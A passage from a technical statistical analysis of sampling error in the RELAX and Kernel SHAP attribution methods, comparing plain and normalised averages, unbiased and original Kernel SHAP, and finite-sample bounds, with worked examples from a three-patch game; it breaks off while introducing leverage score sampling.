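An empirical Bernstein bound avoids the need for a measured range. It takes the range that is certain, such as 0 to 1 for non-negative representations, and combines it with the sample variance $\hat V$ of the terms in the average. In one standard form, for independent terms with a range of width $w$, the error of the average is with probability at least 1 − δ no larger than

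$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(4/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{7\,w\,\ln(4/\delta)}{3(N-1)} .$$

The first part is the estimated standard error times a factor that depends only on δ. The second part is needed because the true variance is unknown, and a sample may have missed rare extreme values. It shrinks as 1/N, much faster than the first, so with many draws the range hardly matters. The bound can validly use sampled values because it already accounts for the chance that $\hat V$ is too low. As with the other bounds, N has to be chosen in advance.

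In the three-patch game, the variance of $v\,M_1$ is 0.1006. If the sample variance equals this, 3,000 draws guarantee an error of at most 0.025 for patch 1 with probability 0.99, a modest gain over Hoeffding's 0.030. With the subtraction, the variance of $(v-0.5)\,M_1$ is only 0.0119, and the guaranteed error falls to 0.0115. This calculation uses $w=1$, which assumes only that $v$ lies between 0 and 1. About 3,700 draws reduce the guaranteed error to 0.01, whereas Hoeffding's inequality needs 26,492 under the same assumption.

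## The actual variance of a RELAX score

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that a score between 0 and 1 can have, which is 1/4. The products $s\,M_i$ usually vary less, and the variance of their plain average over N independent draws is exactly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_i)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s\,M_i)}{N}.$$

In the three-patch game, $v\,M_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.317, so the standard error for patch 1 after 3,000 draws is 0.0058. With that many draws, the error is close to normally distributed, so the estimate is within 0.015 of the target in about 99 percent of runs. This is half the 0.030 that Hoeffding's inequality guarantees. The average absolute error is about 0.0046.

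Even so, the noise is large compared with the gap of 0.0225 between patches 3 and 1, and most of it is unrelated to how important the patches are.

### Noise from counting masks

Suppose the masks switch each part on with probability p and off otherwise. Let $m_i$ be the average similarity among the masks that keep part $i$, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of the similarity among those same masks. Then

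$$\mathrm{Var}(s\,M_i)=p\,\sigma_i^2+p(1-p)\,m_i^2 .$$

The term $p\,\sigma_i^2$ arises because the similarity varies from mask to mask. The term $p(1-p)\,m_i^2$ arises because the product is 0 whenever a mask hides the part. The second term would be present even if every masked image had the same similarity, in which case no part would matter.

For patch 1, $m_1$ is 0.605 and $\sigma_1^2$ is 0.0182, so the two terms are 0.0091 and 0.0915. About 91 percent of the variance comes from whether the mask kept the patch, compared with 95 percent for patch 3.

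With 3,000 masks and p = 1/2, the number of masks that keep the part averages 1,500, with a standard deviation of 27, or 1.8 percent. The score varies by the same percentage. The target scores of patches 3 and 1 differ by only 7 percent.

Counting noise also dominates for photographs, judging by the similarities of 0.50 to 0.84 that Wickstrøm and colleagues measured for REPEAT. A quantity that stays between $a$ and $b$ and has mean $m$ can have a variance of at most $(b-m)(m-a)$. With on-off masks and $p = 1/2$, this bound implies that counting noise makes up at least 88 percent of the score's variance for any image whose similarities stay in that range. The similarities of a single photograph probably span a narrower range, which would make the share higher.

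RELAX's soft masks reduce the counting noise but do not remove it. A pixel's mask value is a weighted average of up to four grid cells, with weights that change with the random offset. The squared weights sum to about 4/9 on average, so away from the image edges the variance of $M_i$ falls from 1/4 to about 1/9. If the similarity were 0.8 for every mask, the plain average over 3,000 masks would have a standard error of $0.8\times\tfrac13/\sqrt{3000}\approx 0.005$. The scores in the REPEAT example map span only about 0.01 on this scale. Because neighbouring pixels share cells, the noise would also form blotches roughly the size of a cell, which are easy to mistake for objects.

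### What the one-pass algorithm computes

The published RELAX maps do pick out objects, and a likely reason is that they do not come from the plain average. Wickstrøm and colleagues wanted to compute the importance of each pixel and its uncertainty in the same loop, so they wrote an algorithm that updates both after every mask. They call it the one-pass version and use it in all their experiments. For importance, the update is

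$$R_i^{(n)}=R_i^{(n-1)}+M_i(n)\,\frac{s(n)-R_i^{(n-1)}}{W_i(n)},\qquad W_i(n)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}M_i(k).$$

Multiply both sides by $W_i(n)$. Since $W_i(n)-M_i(n)=W_i(n-1)$, the result is

$$W_i(n)\,R_i^{(n)}=W_i(n-1)\,R_i^{(n-1)}+M_i(n)\,s(n).$$

Each step adds $M_i(n)\,s(n)$ to a running total, so after N masks

$$R_i^{(N)}=\frac{\sum_n s(n)\,M_i(n)}{\sum_n M_i(n)} .$$

This is the normalised average. The pseudocode starts $W_i$ at a small positive number to avoid dividing by zero, but this starting value makes no practical difference after a few masks.

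The four draws {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {3} in the three-patch game show the effect. For patch 1, the normalised average is 0.50 after the first and second draws and 0.53 after the third. The fourth mask hides patch 1, so the average does not change. It ends 12 percent below its target of 0.605, while the plain average for the same draws is 31 percent above its own target.

The targets differ because the normalised average converges to

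$$r_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,M_i]}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]}=\mathbb{E}[s]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,M_i)}{p},$$

which for on-off masks is simply the average similarity when the part is visible. With p = 1/2, it is twice the quantity in the RELAX theorem, so the exact maps differ only in scale.

The plain and normalised averages differ in more than scale. The factor between them is $N/\sum_n M_i(n)$, and its variation from pixel to pixel in any finite sample is the counting noise. Wickstrøm and colleagues nevertheless describe the plain average as proportional to the normalised one, which they interpret as a density estimate.

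REPEAT also presents RELAX as the plain average, but its example scores of around 0.8 cannot come from that formula with p = 1/2. A similarity is at most 1, so the plain average cannot exceed the average mask value, which is close to 0.5.

The theorem about the number of masks therefore does not cover the maps in either paper. For on-off masks, a simple replacement is to apply Hoeffding's inequality with K, the number of masks that keep part $i$, in place of N. This works because the normalised average is the ordinary mean of K independent similarities. The relevant range is then that of $s$ itself, as intended in REPEAT's theorem. With K = 1,500 and similarities between 0.50 and 0.84, the error stays below 0.0143 with probability at least 0.99, or about 0.007 on the scale of the plain average.

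### Variance and bias of the normalised average

The normalised average is a ratio of two random sums, so its variance has no equally simple exact formula. Subtracting the target gives

$$R_i^{(N)}-r_i=\frac{\frac1N\sum_n M_i(n)\,\big(s(n)-r_i\big)}{\frac1N\sum_n M_i(n)} .$$

The numerator averages to zero and the denominator settles near p. For large N, then,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(R_i^{(N)}\big)\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[M_i^2\,(s-r_i)^2\big]}{N\,p^2},$$

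and with on-off masks this becomes $\sigma_i^2/(pN)$. The $m_i^2$ term has disappeared. What remains is the variance of an ordinary average over the roughly $pN$ masks that keep the part.

Put on the same scale, the plain average has a variance larger by a factor of

$$1+\frac{(1-p)\,m_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

The factor is 11 for patch 1 and 21 for patch 3. It is at least 8 for any image with similarities between 0.50 and 0.84, if the masks are on-off with p = 1/2.

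This also helps explain why RELAX maps can look clean. Suppose an image's similarities average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and no single pixel has much influence on them. With soft masks and 3,000 draws, the normalised average has a standard error of about 0.0011 on a map that spans 0.02, while the plain average has a standard error of 0.0049 on a map that spans 0.01. The 0.05 is a guess, but the comparison does not depend much on it.

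The price of the ratio is a small bias. Expanding the denominator around p gives a leading term of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_i^{(N)}\big]-r_i\approx-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[M_i^2\,(s-r_i)\big]}{N\,p^2}.$$

With on-off masks, $M_i^2$ equals $M_i$, so the leading term of the bias is exactly zero. The remaining bias comes only from runs in which no mask keeps the part, because the algorithm then returns its starting value of 0. With four draws and p = 1/2, this happens in one run out of 16 and lowers the average estimate for patch 1 from 0.605 to 0.567. With 3,000 draws, it essentially never happens.

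Soft masks produce a bias of order 1/N. Since $M_i^2$ never exceeds $M_i$, the leading term of the bias has magnitude at most $(b-a)/(4pN)$ when similarities range from $a$ to $b$. For the range in REPEAT and 3,000 masks, this bound is less than 0.0001, far below the standard error in the example above.

### The gap between patches 3 and 1

To judge which patch matters more, a user needs the difference between two scores, and the two estimators differ most on this quantity. For the plain average, each draw contributes $v\,(M_3-M_1)$ to the difference. This is +0.59 when the mask keeps only patch 3, −0.50 when it keeps only patch 1, and zero when it keeps both or neither. The large positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, leaving a small estimate that depends heavily on which patch was kept alone more often.

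For the normalised average, each draw's effect on the difference is approximately

$$\frac{M_3\,(v-0.65)-M_1\,(v-0.605)}{0.5}.$$

Over the eight masks this never exceeds 0.21 in either direction. The errors of the two patches are also correlated at 0.74, so much of the error cancels in the subtraction. With the plain average the correlation is only 0.30.

| | Plain average | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|
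| Target, patches 1 and 2 | 0.3025 | 0.605 |
| Target, patch 3 | 0.325 | 0.65 |
| Standard deviation per draw, patch 1 | 0.317 | 0.191 |
| Standard deviation per draw, patch 3 | 0.333 | 0.147 |
| Gap between patches 3 and 1 | 0.0225 | 0.045 |
| Standard deviation per draw of the gap | 0.386 | 0.129 |
| Draws until the gap is two standard errors | 1,178 | 33 |

The normalised average needs about 36 times fewer draws for the same reliability. The formula for its variance is only approximate with 33 draws, but the approximation error is too small to explain an advantage this large. Both estimators use the same masks and model runs, so the improvement requires only one extra division per pixel.

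MUPPET's version of RELAX does not divide by the sum of the masks. It passes its results to a general component for mask-based methods. According to Euranova's *Aggregator*, the documentation of that component, the code multiplies each mask by its weight, adds up the products and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. With cosine similarities as weights, this is the plain average up to scale, so it includes the counting noise.

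The rescaling can make matters worse. If every mask gives an image a similarity of 0.8, no pixel matters, and the normalised average is a flat map of 0.8. The MUPPET sum is 0.8 times the total mask value at each pixel, which varies at random, and the rescaling turns this variation into a map with a full range of colours. Euranova's code returns a blank map if all the values are equal, but with random masks they almost never are.

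### Two checks on photographs

Wickstrøm and colleagues ran two experiments on the estimates. In one, they took 10 random PASCAL VOC photographs and measured how the absolute error shrinks as the number of masks grows. Computing the exact score for a photograph is infeasible, so they used the average of 10 runs with 10,000 masks each as the reference value for each image. They found errors far below their bound.

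The reference is accurate enough for this purpose. It uses 100,000 masks, so its standard error is about 17 percent as large as that of a 3,000-mask estimate. If the two use separate masks, the error in the reference increases the measured error by only about 1.5 percent.

But the experiment does not test the theorem. If it used the one-pass version, as all the experiments are supposed to, it measured the error of the normalised average, whereas the bound applies to the plain average. It also compares an average error with a limit that only a fraction δ of runs may exceed. For normally distributed errors and δ = 0.01, that alone accounts for a factor of 3.2 between the error and the bound. In the three-patch game, the average error of the normalised estimate for patch 1 after 3,000 draws is about 0.0028, roughly a tenth of the bound of 0.030. A large gap follows from the algebra, even though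 the theorem is correct.

The other experiment is harder to reconcile with the formulas. Wickstrøm and colleagues used 50 photographs from the same collection to compare the one-pass version with a two-pass version, which they define as the plain average followed by a separate calculation of the uncertainty. They report that the two importance estimates differed very little, especially with many masks.

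With p = 1/2, that cannot be right if the two-pass code follows the printed formula, because the plain average would converge to half the normalised one. For similarities of at least 0.50, the difference would settle at 0.25 or more, and more masks would not reduce it.

So the two-pass code probably normalised in some way too. If it divided by the sum of the masks and used the same masks as the one-pass code, the two results would agree almost exactly for any number of masks. A difference that shrinks as the number of masks grows fits better with two separate sets of masks, or with dividing by the expected sum $pN$, as RISE does. The published pseudocode covers only the one-pass version, so it does not show how the two-pass code normalised. Either way, the reported agreement is not evidence that the plain and normalised averages are interchangeable.

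Wickstrøm and colleagues also credit the one-pass version with needing half as many masks, because the two-pass version goes through the masks twice. But the second pass needs no new model runs if the program stores the 3,000 similarities and regenerates the masks from the random seed. Dividing by the mask sum gives a larger saving, which they do not mention as an advantage.

### How much maps change between runs

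Repeated runs give some evidence about the noise in practice, mostly for summary scores. In the main RELAX experiments, Wickstrøm and colleagues ran the pointing game three times on the same 1,000 images, so only the masks changed. The standard deviations were 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, or one to three images. That spread would arise if 4 to 36 images each had a 50% chance of a hit and the rest gave the same result every time. The highest-scoring pixel therefore seldom moves between object and background, but it may move within an object, and the rest of the map may also change.

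Entropy is a poor measure of how stable RELAX's uncertainty maps are, because the maps are almost uniform and entropy hardly reacts to small changes in such a map. In REPEAT, Wickstrøm and colleagues report that the entropy averaged 10.82 over three runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.000009, and take this as a sign of stability. The highest possible entropy for a map of 50,176 pixels is ln 50,176, or 10.823. Random variation of 1 percent from pixel to pixel would lower the entropy by only about 0.00005, so it would be stable even if the pattern in the maps were different every time.

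Wickstrøm and colleagues varied the number of RELAX runs that REPEAT combines and measured robustness, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly (lower is better). For AlexNet on PASCAL VOC, they got 0.21 with 10 runs, 0.14 with 20 and 0.12 with 30. If the score were pure sampling noise, it would fall from 0.21 to 0.15 and then 0.12. Three rounded numbers are weak evidence, but they suggest that much of the apparent sensitivity to the input is noise from the masks. The localisation score, which measures how well the maps match the annotated objects, stayed at 0.70 throughout, so a localisation benchmark would not have revealed the noise.

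## Bias and variance of Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP fits a regression to its draws instead of averaging them, which makes its error harder to calculate than RELAX's. The original estimator has a small bias that is hard to determine. Covert and Lee built an unbiased version, but on the four datasets where they compared the two, it needed between 24 and 1,269 times as many draws for the same accuracy. Most of the unbiased version's extra noise resembles the counting noise in RELAX's plain average.

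### The algorithm

We write each coalition as a vector $z$ of $d$ zeros and ones, with $z_i=1$ if part $i$ is visible. The original Kernel SHAP works as follows.

1. Run the model on the intact input and on the fully hidden one. The difference $\Delta=v(D)-v(\varnothing)$ is the total that the scores must add up to.
2. Draw a coalition size $k$ between 1 and d − 1 with probability proportional to $1/(k(d-k))$, then pick one of the coalitions of that size, all equally likely.
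3. Run the model on that coalition to get $v(z)$. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N draws.
4. Choose the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(v(\varnothing)+z(n)^{\top}\beta-v\big(z(n)\big)\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\beta_i=\Delta .$$

The Shapley kernel is used only for the sampling in step 2. The regression weights all draws equally, because coalitions with a large kernel weight are already drawn more often. The whole procedure takes N + 2 model runs.

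The standard SHAP software can also add a penalty to the regression, such as one that pushes small coefficients to zero. Such a penalty introduces its own bias, and the results below are for the regression without it.

### The closed form

Let $Z$ be a random coalition drawn as in step 2. The exact regression, over all coalitions, depends on one matrix and one vector:

$$A=\mathbb{E}[ZZ^{\top}],\qquad b=\mathbb{E}\big[Z\,(v(Z)-v(\varnothing))\big].$$

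Covert and Lee solve the constrained problem with a Lagrange multiplier. With $\mathbf 1$ for the vector of ones, the solution is

$$\phi=A^{-1}\Big(b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}A^{-1}b-\Delta}{\mathbf 1^{\top}A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\Big).$$

Without the constraint, the answer would be $A^{-1}b$. The fraction corrects for the amount by which those coefficients miss the required total.

The matrix $A$ does not depend on the model. Its diagonal entries are the probability that a given part is visible, which is 1/2 for every d. Its other entries are the probability that two given parts are both visible, which is the same for every pair. A matrix this regular is easy to invert, and the solution simplifies to

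$$\phi_i=\frac{\Delta}{d}+2H_{d-1}\,(b_i-\bar b),\qquad H_{d-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1},$$

where $\bar b$ is the average of the d entries of $b$. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*, derive an equivalent form. Each part gets an equal share of the total, plus or minus an amount that depends on how its $b_i$ compares with the average.

The entry $b_i$ is almost a RELAX score, except that the masks follow the Shapley kernel and the output is measured from $v(\varnothing)$.

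The formula holds in the three-patch game. For d = 3, sizes 1 and 2 are equally likely, so each of the six partial coalitions has probability 1/6. $A$ has 1/2 on its diagonal and 1/6 elsewhere. Only coalitions with patch 3 have a value above 0.50, and each exceeds it by 0.09. Patches 1 and 2 each appear in one of these coalitions, so $b_1=b_2=0.09/6=0.015$. Patch 3 appears in all three, so $b_3=0.045$.

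The average of these entries is 0.025, $2H_2$ is 3, and Δ/3 is 0.11. So $\phi_i=3b_i-0.075+0.11=3b_i+0.035$, which gives 0.08, 0.08 and 0.17, the Shapley values.

### Is the original estimator biased?

The original Kernel SHAP replaces $A$ and $b$ with averages over the sampled coalitions, $\hat A$ and $\hat b$. If $v$ is bounded, these averages converge to $A$ and $b$ as $N$ grows, and the solution converges to its exact value, so the estimator is consistent.

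At a fixed N, the Kernel SHAP estimator can be biased even though $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ are unbiased, because the solution uses the inverse of $\hat A$, and the inverse of an unbiased estimate is generally biased. For example, a number that is 1 or 3 with equal probability averages 2, but its reciprocal averages 2/3, not 1/2. $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ also use the same draws, so their errors are related.

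*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) criticised existing attribution papers for not addressing the uncertainty in their results. Covert and Lee cite it as questioning whether Kernel SHAP is unbiased, and they leave the question open.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) state in *Shapley Values* that Kernel SHAP is not unbiased. At any N, the sampled coalitions may be too few or too similar to determine the coefficients. Because the regression then has many solutions, the estimator has no well-defined average. In the three-patch game, the coefficients are undetermined when every draw is either one particular coalition or its complement, such as {1} and {2, 3}. The probability of this is $3^{1-N}$, or 1 in 27 for four draws and 1 in 19,683 for ten.

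Among runs that have a unique solution, the estimator is unbiased for three features but can be biased for four. For example, let $v$ be 1 if features 1, 2 and 3 are all visible and 0 otherwise, so that feature 4 has no effect and its Shapley value is 0. With three draws, 47 percent of runs have a unique solution. Averaged over those runs, the estimate for feature 4 is −1/140, or about −0.007. Its standard deviation is 0.55, so the bias is tiny compared with the noise.

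Biases should generally be small. Each sampled coalition gives an equation for the sum of its members' coefficients. Its complement gives another equation for the same sum, because all coefficients together must equal Δ. The two coalitions are equally likely, so on average the regression uses the mean of the two values. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that this mean equals the sum of the members' Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features. Therefore, in runs with a unique solution, only interactions among three or more features can cause bias.

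### Unbiased Kernel SHAP

Covert and Lee remove the bias by not estimating $A$. Since they know the distribution of the coalitions, they can compute $A$ exactly without running the model, and only $b$ has to come from the draws:

$$\bar b_N=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}z(n)\,v\big(z(n)\big)-\mathbb{E}[Z]\,v(\varnothing).$$

They put this into the closed form along with the exact $A$. The result is a linear function of $\bar b_N$, whose expectation is $b$, so its own expectation is exactly the vector of Shapley values. In the simplified form, with $k(n)$ for the number of visible parts in draw n, the estimate is

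$$\bar\phi_i=\frac{\Delta}{d}+\frac{2H_{d-1}}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}v\big(z(n)\big)\Big(z_i(n)-\frac{k(n)}{d}\Big).$$

The formula no longer contains a regression. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their version of it that the regression is another form of direct sampling. That is true of unbiased Kernel SHAP, but the original Kernel SHAP solves a new regression for each sample, which turns out to be its main advantage.

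Because the unbiased estimate is built from an average of independent terms, its covariance matrix has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar\phi)=\frac1N\,C\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(Zv(Z)\big)\,C^{\top},\qquad C=A^{-1}-\frac{A^{-1}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}A^{-1}}{\mathbf 1^{\top}A^{-1}\mathbf 1}.$$

The matrix $C$ subtracts the average from each entry of a vector and multiplies the result by $2H_{d-1}$. For three patches, it turns each entry $v_i$ into $3v_i - (v_1 + v_2 + v_3)$. The variance falls as $1/N$, and the central limit theorem makes the errors approximately normal for large $N$.

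### Where the extra noise comes from

For the four draws {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {3} in the three-patch game, the two versions use the same four model outputs but give very different scores.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Original Kernel SHAP | −0.048 | 0.192 | 0.186 |
| Unbiased Kernel SHAP | 0.485 | −0.333 | 0.178 |

Four draws are too few for either version to be accurate, but the unbiased version's errors for patches 1 and 2 are more than three times as large as the other's. This is again due to noise in how often each patch is drawn. Patch 1 appears in three of the four draws, which raises its estimate, and patch 2 appears in only one, which lowers its.

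If the 0.24 bonus when all three patches are visible is removed, the game becomes additive, with Shapley values of 0, 0 and 0.09. The four sampled outputs don't change, because the bonus affected only the full coalition. The original estimator now returns the Shapley values exactly, while the unbiased version makes the same errors as before.

Some algebra shows that this holds for any game. Let $\varepsilon(z)=v(z)-v(\varnothing)-z^{\top}\phi$ be the residual, the part of $v$ that the additive model with the true Shapley values fails to explain. Substituting this into $\hat b$ gives $\hat b=\hat A\phi+\frac1N\sum_n z(n)\,\varepsilon(z(n))$. In the closed form the term $\hat A\phi$ reproduces $\phi$ exactly, whatever the sample, and the error is

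$$\hat\phi-\phi=\hat C\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}z(n)\,\varepsilon\big(z(n)\big),$$

where $\hat C$ is the matrix $C$ computed from $\hat A$. For an additive game, every residual is zero, and so is the error, as soon as the draws determine the coefficients. All the noise of the original estimator therefore comes from interactions. In the unbiased version, $v$ itself takes the place of $\varepsilon$, and its additive part and its constant part both add noise.

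That explains why using the exact $A$ makes the estimate worse. If a part turns up too often in the sample, its entry in $\hat b$ rises, but $\hat A$ changes in a matching way, and solving the regression cancels the two errors. With the exact $A$, nothing offsets the error in $\bar b_N$.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, find the same pattern across a wide family of estimators for Shapley, Banzhaf and related values. The main part of the error is always a weighted average of the difference between $v$ and an approximation to it, which they call a surrogate. The surrogate is zero for unbiased Kernel SHAP. For the original Kernel SHAP, it is the best additive fit to $v$, which does not have to be known in advance. They analyse a variant of the original's regression with a small penalty on large coefficients,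 so that there is a unique solution for every sample.

Their family also includes estimators that divide by the number of draws in a group, such as a Banzhaf estimator that averages separately over the coalitions with and without a feature. The same algebra applies to RELAX's normalised average, where dividing by the sum of the masks has nearly the same effect as subtracting the constant $r_i$ from every similarity. The regression similarly has nearly the effect of subtracting an additive model from every output, while the plain average and unbiased Kernel SHAP involve no such subtraction.

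### The effect of a constant

Much of the noise in the unbiased version is avoidable without a regression. Adding a constant to $v$ for all partial coalitions leaves the expected estimate unchanged, because $z_i-k/d$ averages to zero. The variance does change. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, give a formula for the total squared error of unbiased estimators of this kind. With coalitions drawn from the Shapley kernel, it becomes

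$$\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(\bar\phi_i)=\frac1N\Big[2(d-1)H_{d-1}\,\overline{v^2}-\sum_i\Big(\phi_i-\frac{\Delta}{d}\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $\overline{v^2}$ is the mean square of $v$ over the partial coalitions, with equal weight on every coalition size. The mean square depends on the distance of $v$ from zero, which has nothing to do with any part's importance.

For a 7 × 7 grid, the factor in front of $\overline{v^2}$ is about 428. Suppose $v$ is the cosine similarity, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 over these coalitions. After 3,000 draws, the standard error for a typical cell is 0.044. If similarities are never negative, the 49 Shapley values sum to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.02, less than half the standard error. Subtracting 0.8 from every sampled similarity reduces the standard error to 0.0054.

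The original estimator subtracts $v(\varnothing)$ from each output, and Covert and Lee could have done the same in their unbiased version without any drawback. They instead subtract its average contribution, $\mathbb{E}[Z]\,v(\varnothing)$, once at the end. This shifts every entry of $\bar b_N$ by the same amount, and $C$ removes the shift, so the subtraction does not reduce the noise.

The table compares the two published versions with this cheap repair in the three-patch game. The figures for the original are its large-sample values.

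| | Unbiased | Original | Unbiased, with $v(\varnothing)$ subtracted from each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation per draw, patch 1 | 0.773 | 0.179 | 0.085 |
| Standard deviation per draw, patch 3 | 0.771 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Standard deviation per draw, gap between patches 3 and 1 | 1.336 | 0.310 | 0.127 |
| Draws until the gap is two standard errors | 883 | 48 | 8 |

The original needs about one-eighteenth as many draws as the unbiased version to separate the patches, and the repaired version needs fewer still. This ranking is specific to this game, where no partial coalition contains the bonus but the regression must match the full coalition and so misses all the partial ones. In a game with large additive effects and weak interactions, the order reverses, because the regression removes the additive effects from the noise and subtracting a constant does not.

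So the original estimator does not have lower variance than every unbiased one. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) reports that attempts to make regression methods unbiased have generally led to much higher variance, and cites Covert and Lee's version as its example, but it does not show that this must always happen.

### Measurements on tabular data

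Covert and Lee compared the estimators on real models. For one prediction in an income classification task on census data, they ran each estimator 250 times and split the squared error into variance and squared bias. Variance made up most of the error for both. The original estimator had almost no bias and a much lower variance than the other.

Covert and Lee then repeated the measurement for 100 predictions from each of three datasets, with 256 draws per run and 100 runs per prediction. The unbiased version had the larger measured bias. On the German credit data, its squared bias was 0.0026 and its variance was 0.2561. Covert and Lee attribute this bias to estimation error, and the results support their explanation. Even with an unbiased estimator, the average of 100 runs has an expected squared distance from the truth equal to the variance divided by 100, which here is 0.0026. The census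 and bank marketing figures match in the same way.

The original estimator's squared bias rounds to 0.0000 on all three datasets, so it is below 0.00005. The estimator's variance on the census data is 0.0007, so the squared bias there is at most about 7 percent of the variance, a minor part of the error.

A further comparison covers 100 predictions from each of four datasets. The figures below are the numbers of draws needed to reach the same mean squared error, relative to the fastest method tested, the original estimator with paired sampling.

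| Dataset | Unbiased | Original | Unbiased divided by original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 380.63 | 12.74 | 30 |
| Bank marketing | 176.45 | 7.41 | 24 |
| German credit | 17,437.44 | 13.74 | 1,269 |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 90.40 | 2.49 | 36 |

Covert and Lee measured the variances at 2,048 draws and took their ratios instead of running each method until it converged. This is legitimate if the bias is negligible and the variance falls as 1/N, where N is the number of draws. They checked the 1/N rate on several predictions by multiplying the variance by N, and the product stayed roughly constant.

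The variance formula may explain why the German credit result looks so extreme. With the dataset's 20 features, a variance of 0.2561 at 256 draws implies that the root mean square of $v$ is about 0.70. In this dataset, 70 percent of applicants are good credit risks, so a model that predicts the probability of good credit would have outputs around that level. Most of the unbiased version's noise would then come from a constant of about 0.7, and subtracting $v(\varnothing)$ would probably have closed much of the gap.

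All four datasets are tabular, and none of the models is a feature extractor. Interactions between image patches may well be stronger, which would raise the variance of the original estimator and reduce its advantage. The high baseline of a cosine similarity would widen it.

### Asymptotic normality

Covert and Lee could give the large-sample distribution of the unbiased version, but not of the original. Mayer and Wüthrich supply it. If $v$ is not additive, then as N grows,

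$$\sqrt N\,(\hat\phi-\phi)\;\to\;\mathcal N\big(0,\;C\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z\varepsilon(Z))\,C^{\top}\big).$$

They state the covariance in a different form, after using the constraint to eliminate one coefficient. Written this way, it is the formula for the unbiased version with the residual $\varepsilon$ in place of $v$. It follows from the error formula above, because $\hat C$ converges to $C$ and the central limit theorem applies to the average of $z\,\varepsilon(z)$. The result confirms that the variance falls as $1/N$ and gives the constant. For additive games, the residual is zero, so the covariance is also zero.

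Williamson and Feng (2020) proved a very similar result in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* before Mayer and Wüthrich, who believe theirs is new. Williamson and Feng study how useful a feature is for prediction across a whole population, so their estimates have an error from limited data as well as one from sampling coalitions. Their proof treats the two errors separately, and the part about coalitions covers the same constrained regression, with a covariance that also depends on its residuals. They warn that their theory does not extend to the importance of features for a single observation, but that difficulty comes from estimating $v$ from data and does not arise when $v$ is the output of a fixed model.

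To test the formula, Mayer and Wüthrich used a game with four features and $v(z)=\exp(z^{\top}\beta)-1$, where $\beta=(-0.5,\,0.1,\,0.8,\,-0.2)$. The exponential makes the features interact. The exact Shapley values are about −0.603, 0.119, 0.945 and −0.240. They ran the original estimator 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes from 256 to 65,536, keeping only samples that determined the coefficients. The observed standard deviations closely matched the predicted ones, even at 256 draws.

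They also report negligible bias, but their printed formula averages the absolute errors. For normally distributed errors, that average is about 80 percent of the standard deviation, so it could not be negligible. They presumably calculated the bias correctly, by averaging the signed errors.

The test is easy because four features have only 14 partial coalitions, and 256 draws produce each of them 12 to 23 times on average. On a 7 × 7 grid, the same number of draws covers almost none of the possible coalitions, and the regression must estimate 48 free coefficients from 256 outputs. Determining how many draws such a problem needs requires finite-sample guarantees, which a limit theorem does not provide.

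Mayer and Wüthrich also computed the predicted standard deviations from the exact Shapley values, which a user does not have. They suggest estimating the covariance from the sampled coalitions and the fitted coefficients. But a regression fits its own sample better than it fits new coalitions, so the estimated residuals are too small. With 48 free coefficients, the residual variance is underestimated by about 19 percent at 256 draws and by under 2 percent at 3,000 draws, according to a standard rule of thumb.

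## Accuracy guarantees for Kernel SHAP with a limited number of samples

Mayer and Wüthrich's theorem describes the error of Kernel SHAP only in the limit of many draws. A finite-sample guarantee, like the RELAX bound, holds for a given number of draws N.

In a game with 49 cells, let v be 1 for one particular coalition of 24 cells and 0 for every other coalition. There are about $6.3\times10^{13}$ coalitions of that size, so 3,000 draws will almost certainly miss the one where v is 1. Every sampled output is then 0, and so are all the scores and any standard error computed from the sample. The limit theorem still holds for this game, but it gives a good approximation only when the sample is extremely large.

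*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) modifies Kernel SHAP by changing which coalitions it draws. The modified method, Leverage SHAP, has a strong finite-sample guarantee, which Kernel SHAP lacked at the time.

### Leverage scores

The leverage score of a data point in a regression is the amount by which the fitted value at that point rises when its observed value rises by 1. It lies between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the fit must pass through the point, because no other point carries the same information. For a matrix $X$ with rows $x_j$, the score of row j is

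$$\ell_j=x_j\,(X^{\top}X)^{+}\,x_j^{\top},$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The scores add up to the number of free coefficients.

Leaving out a row with high leverage does more damage than leaving out one whose information other rows repeat, so statisticians often sample rows in proportion to their leverage. Computing leverage scores normally requires the whole matrix, which for Kernel SHAP has $2^d-2$ rows, but Musco and Witter used symmetry to derive a closed-form formula for them.

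1. Give every part the equal share Δ/d and let the regression find only the deviations from it, which must sum to zero. The row of a coalition z with k parts becomes $\sqrt{w_k}\,\big(z-\tfrac kd\mathbf 1\big)$, with $w_k=1/\big(\binom dk k(d-k)\big)$. This is the Shapley kernel without its constant factor d − 1.
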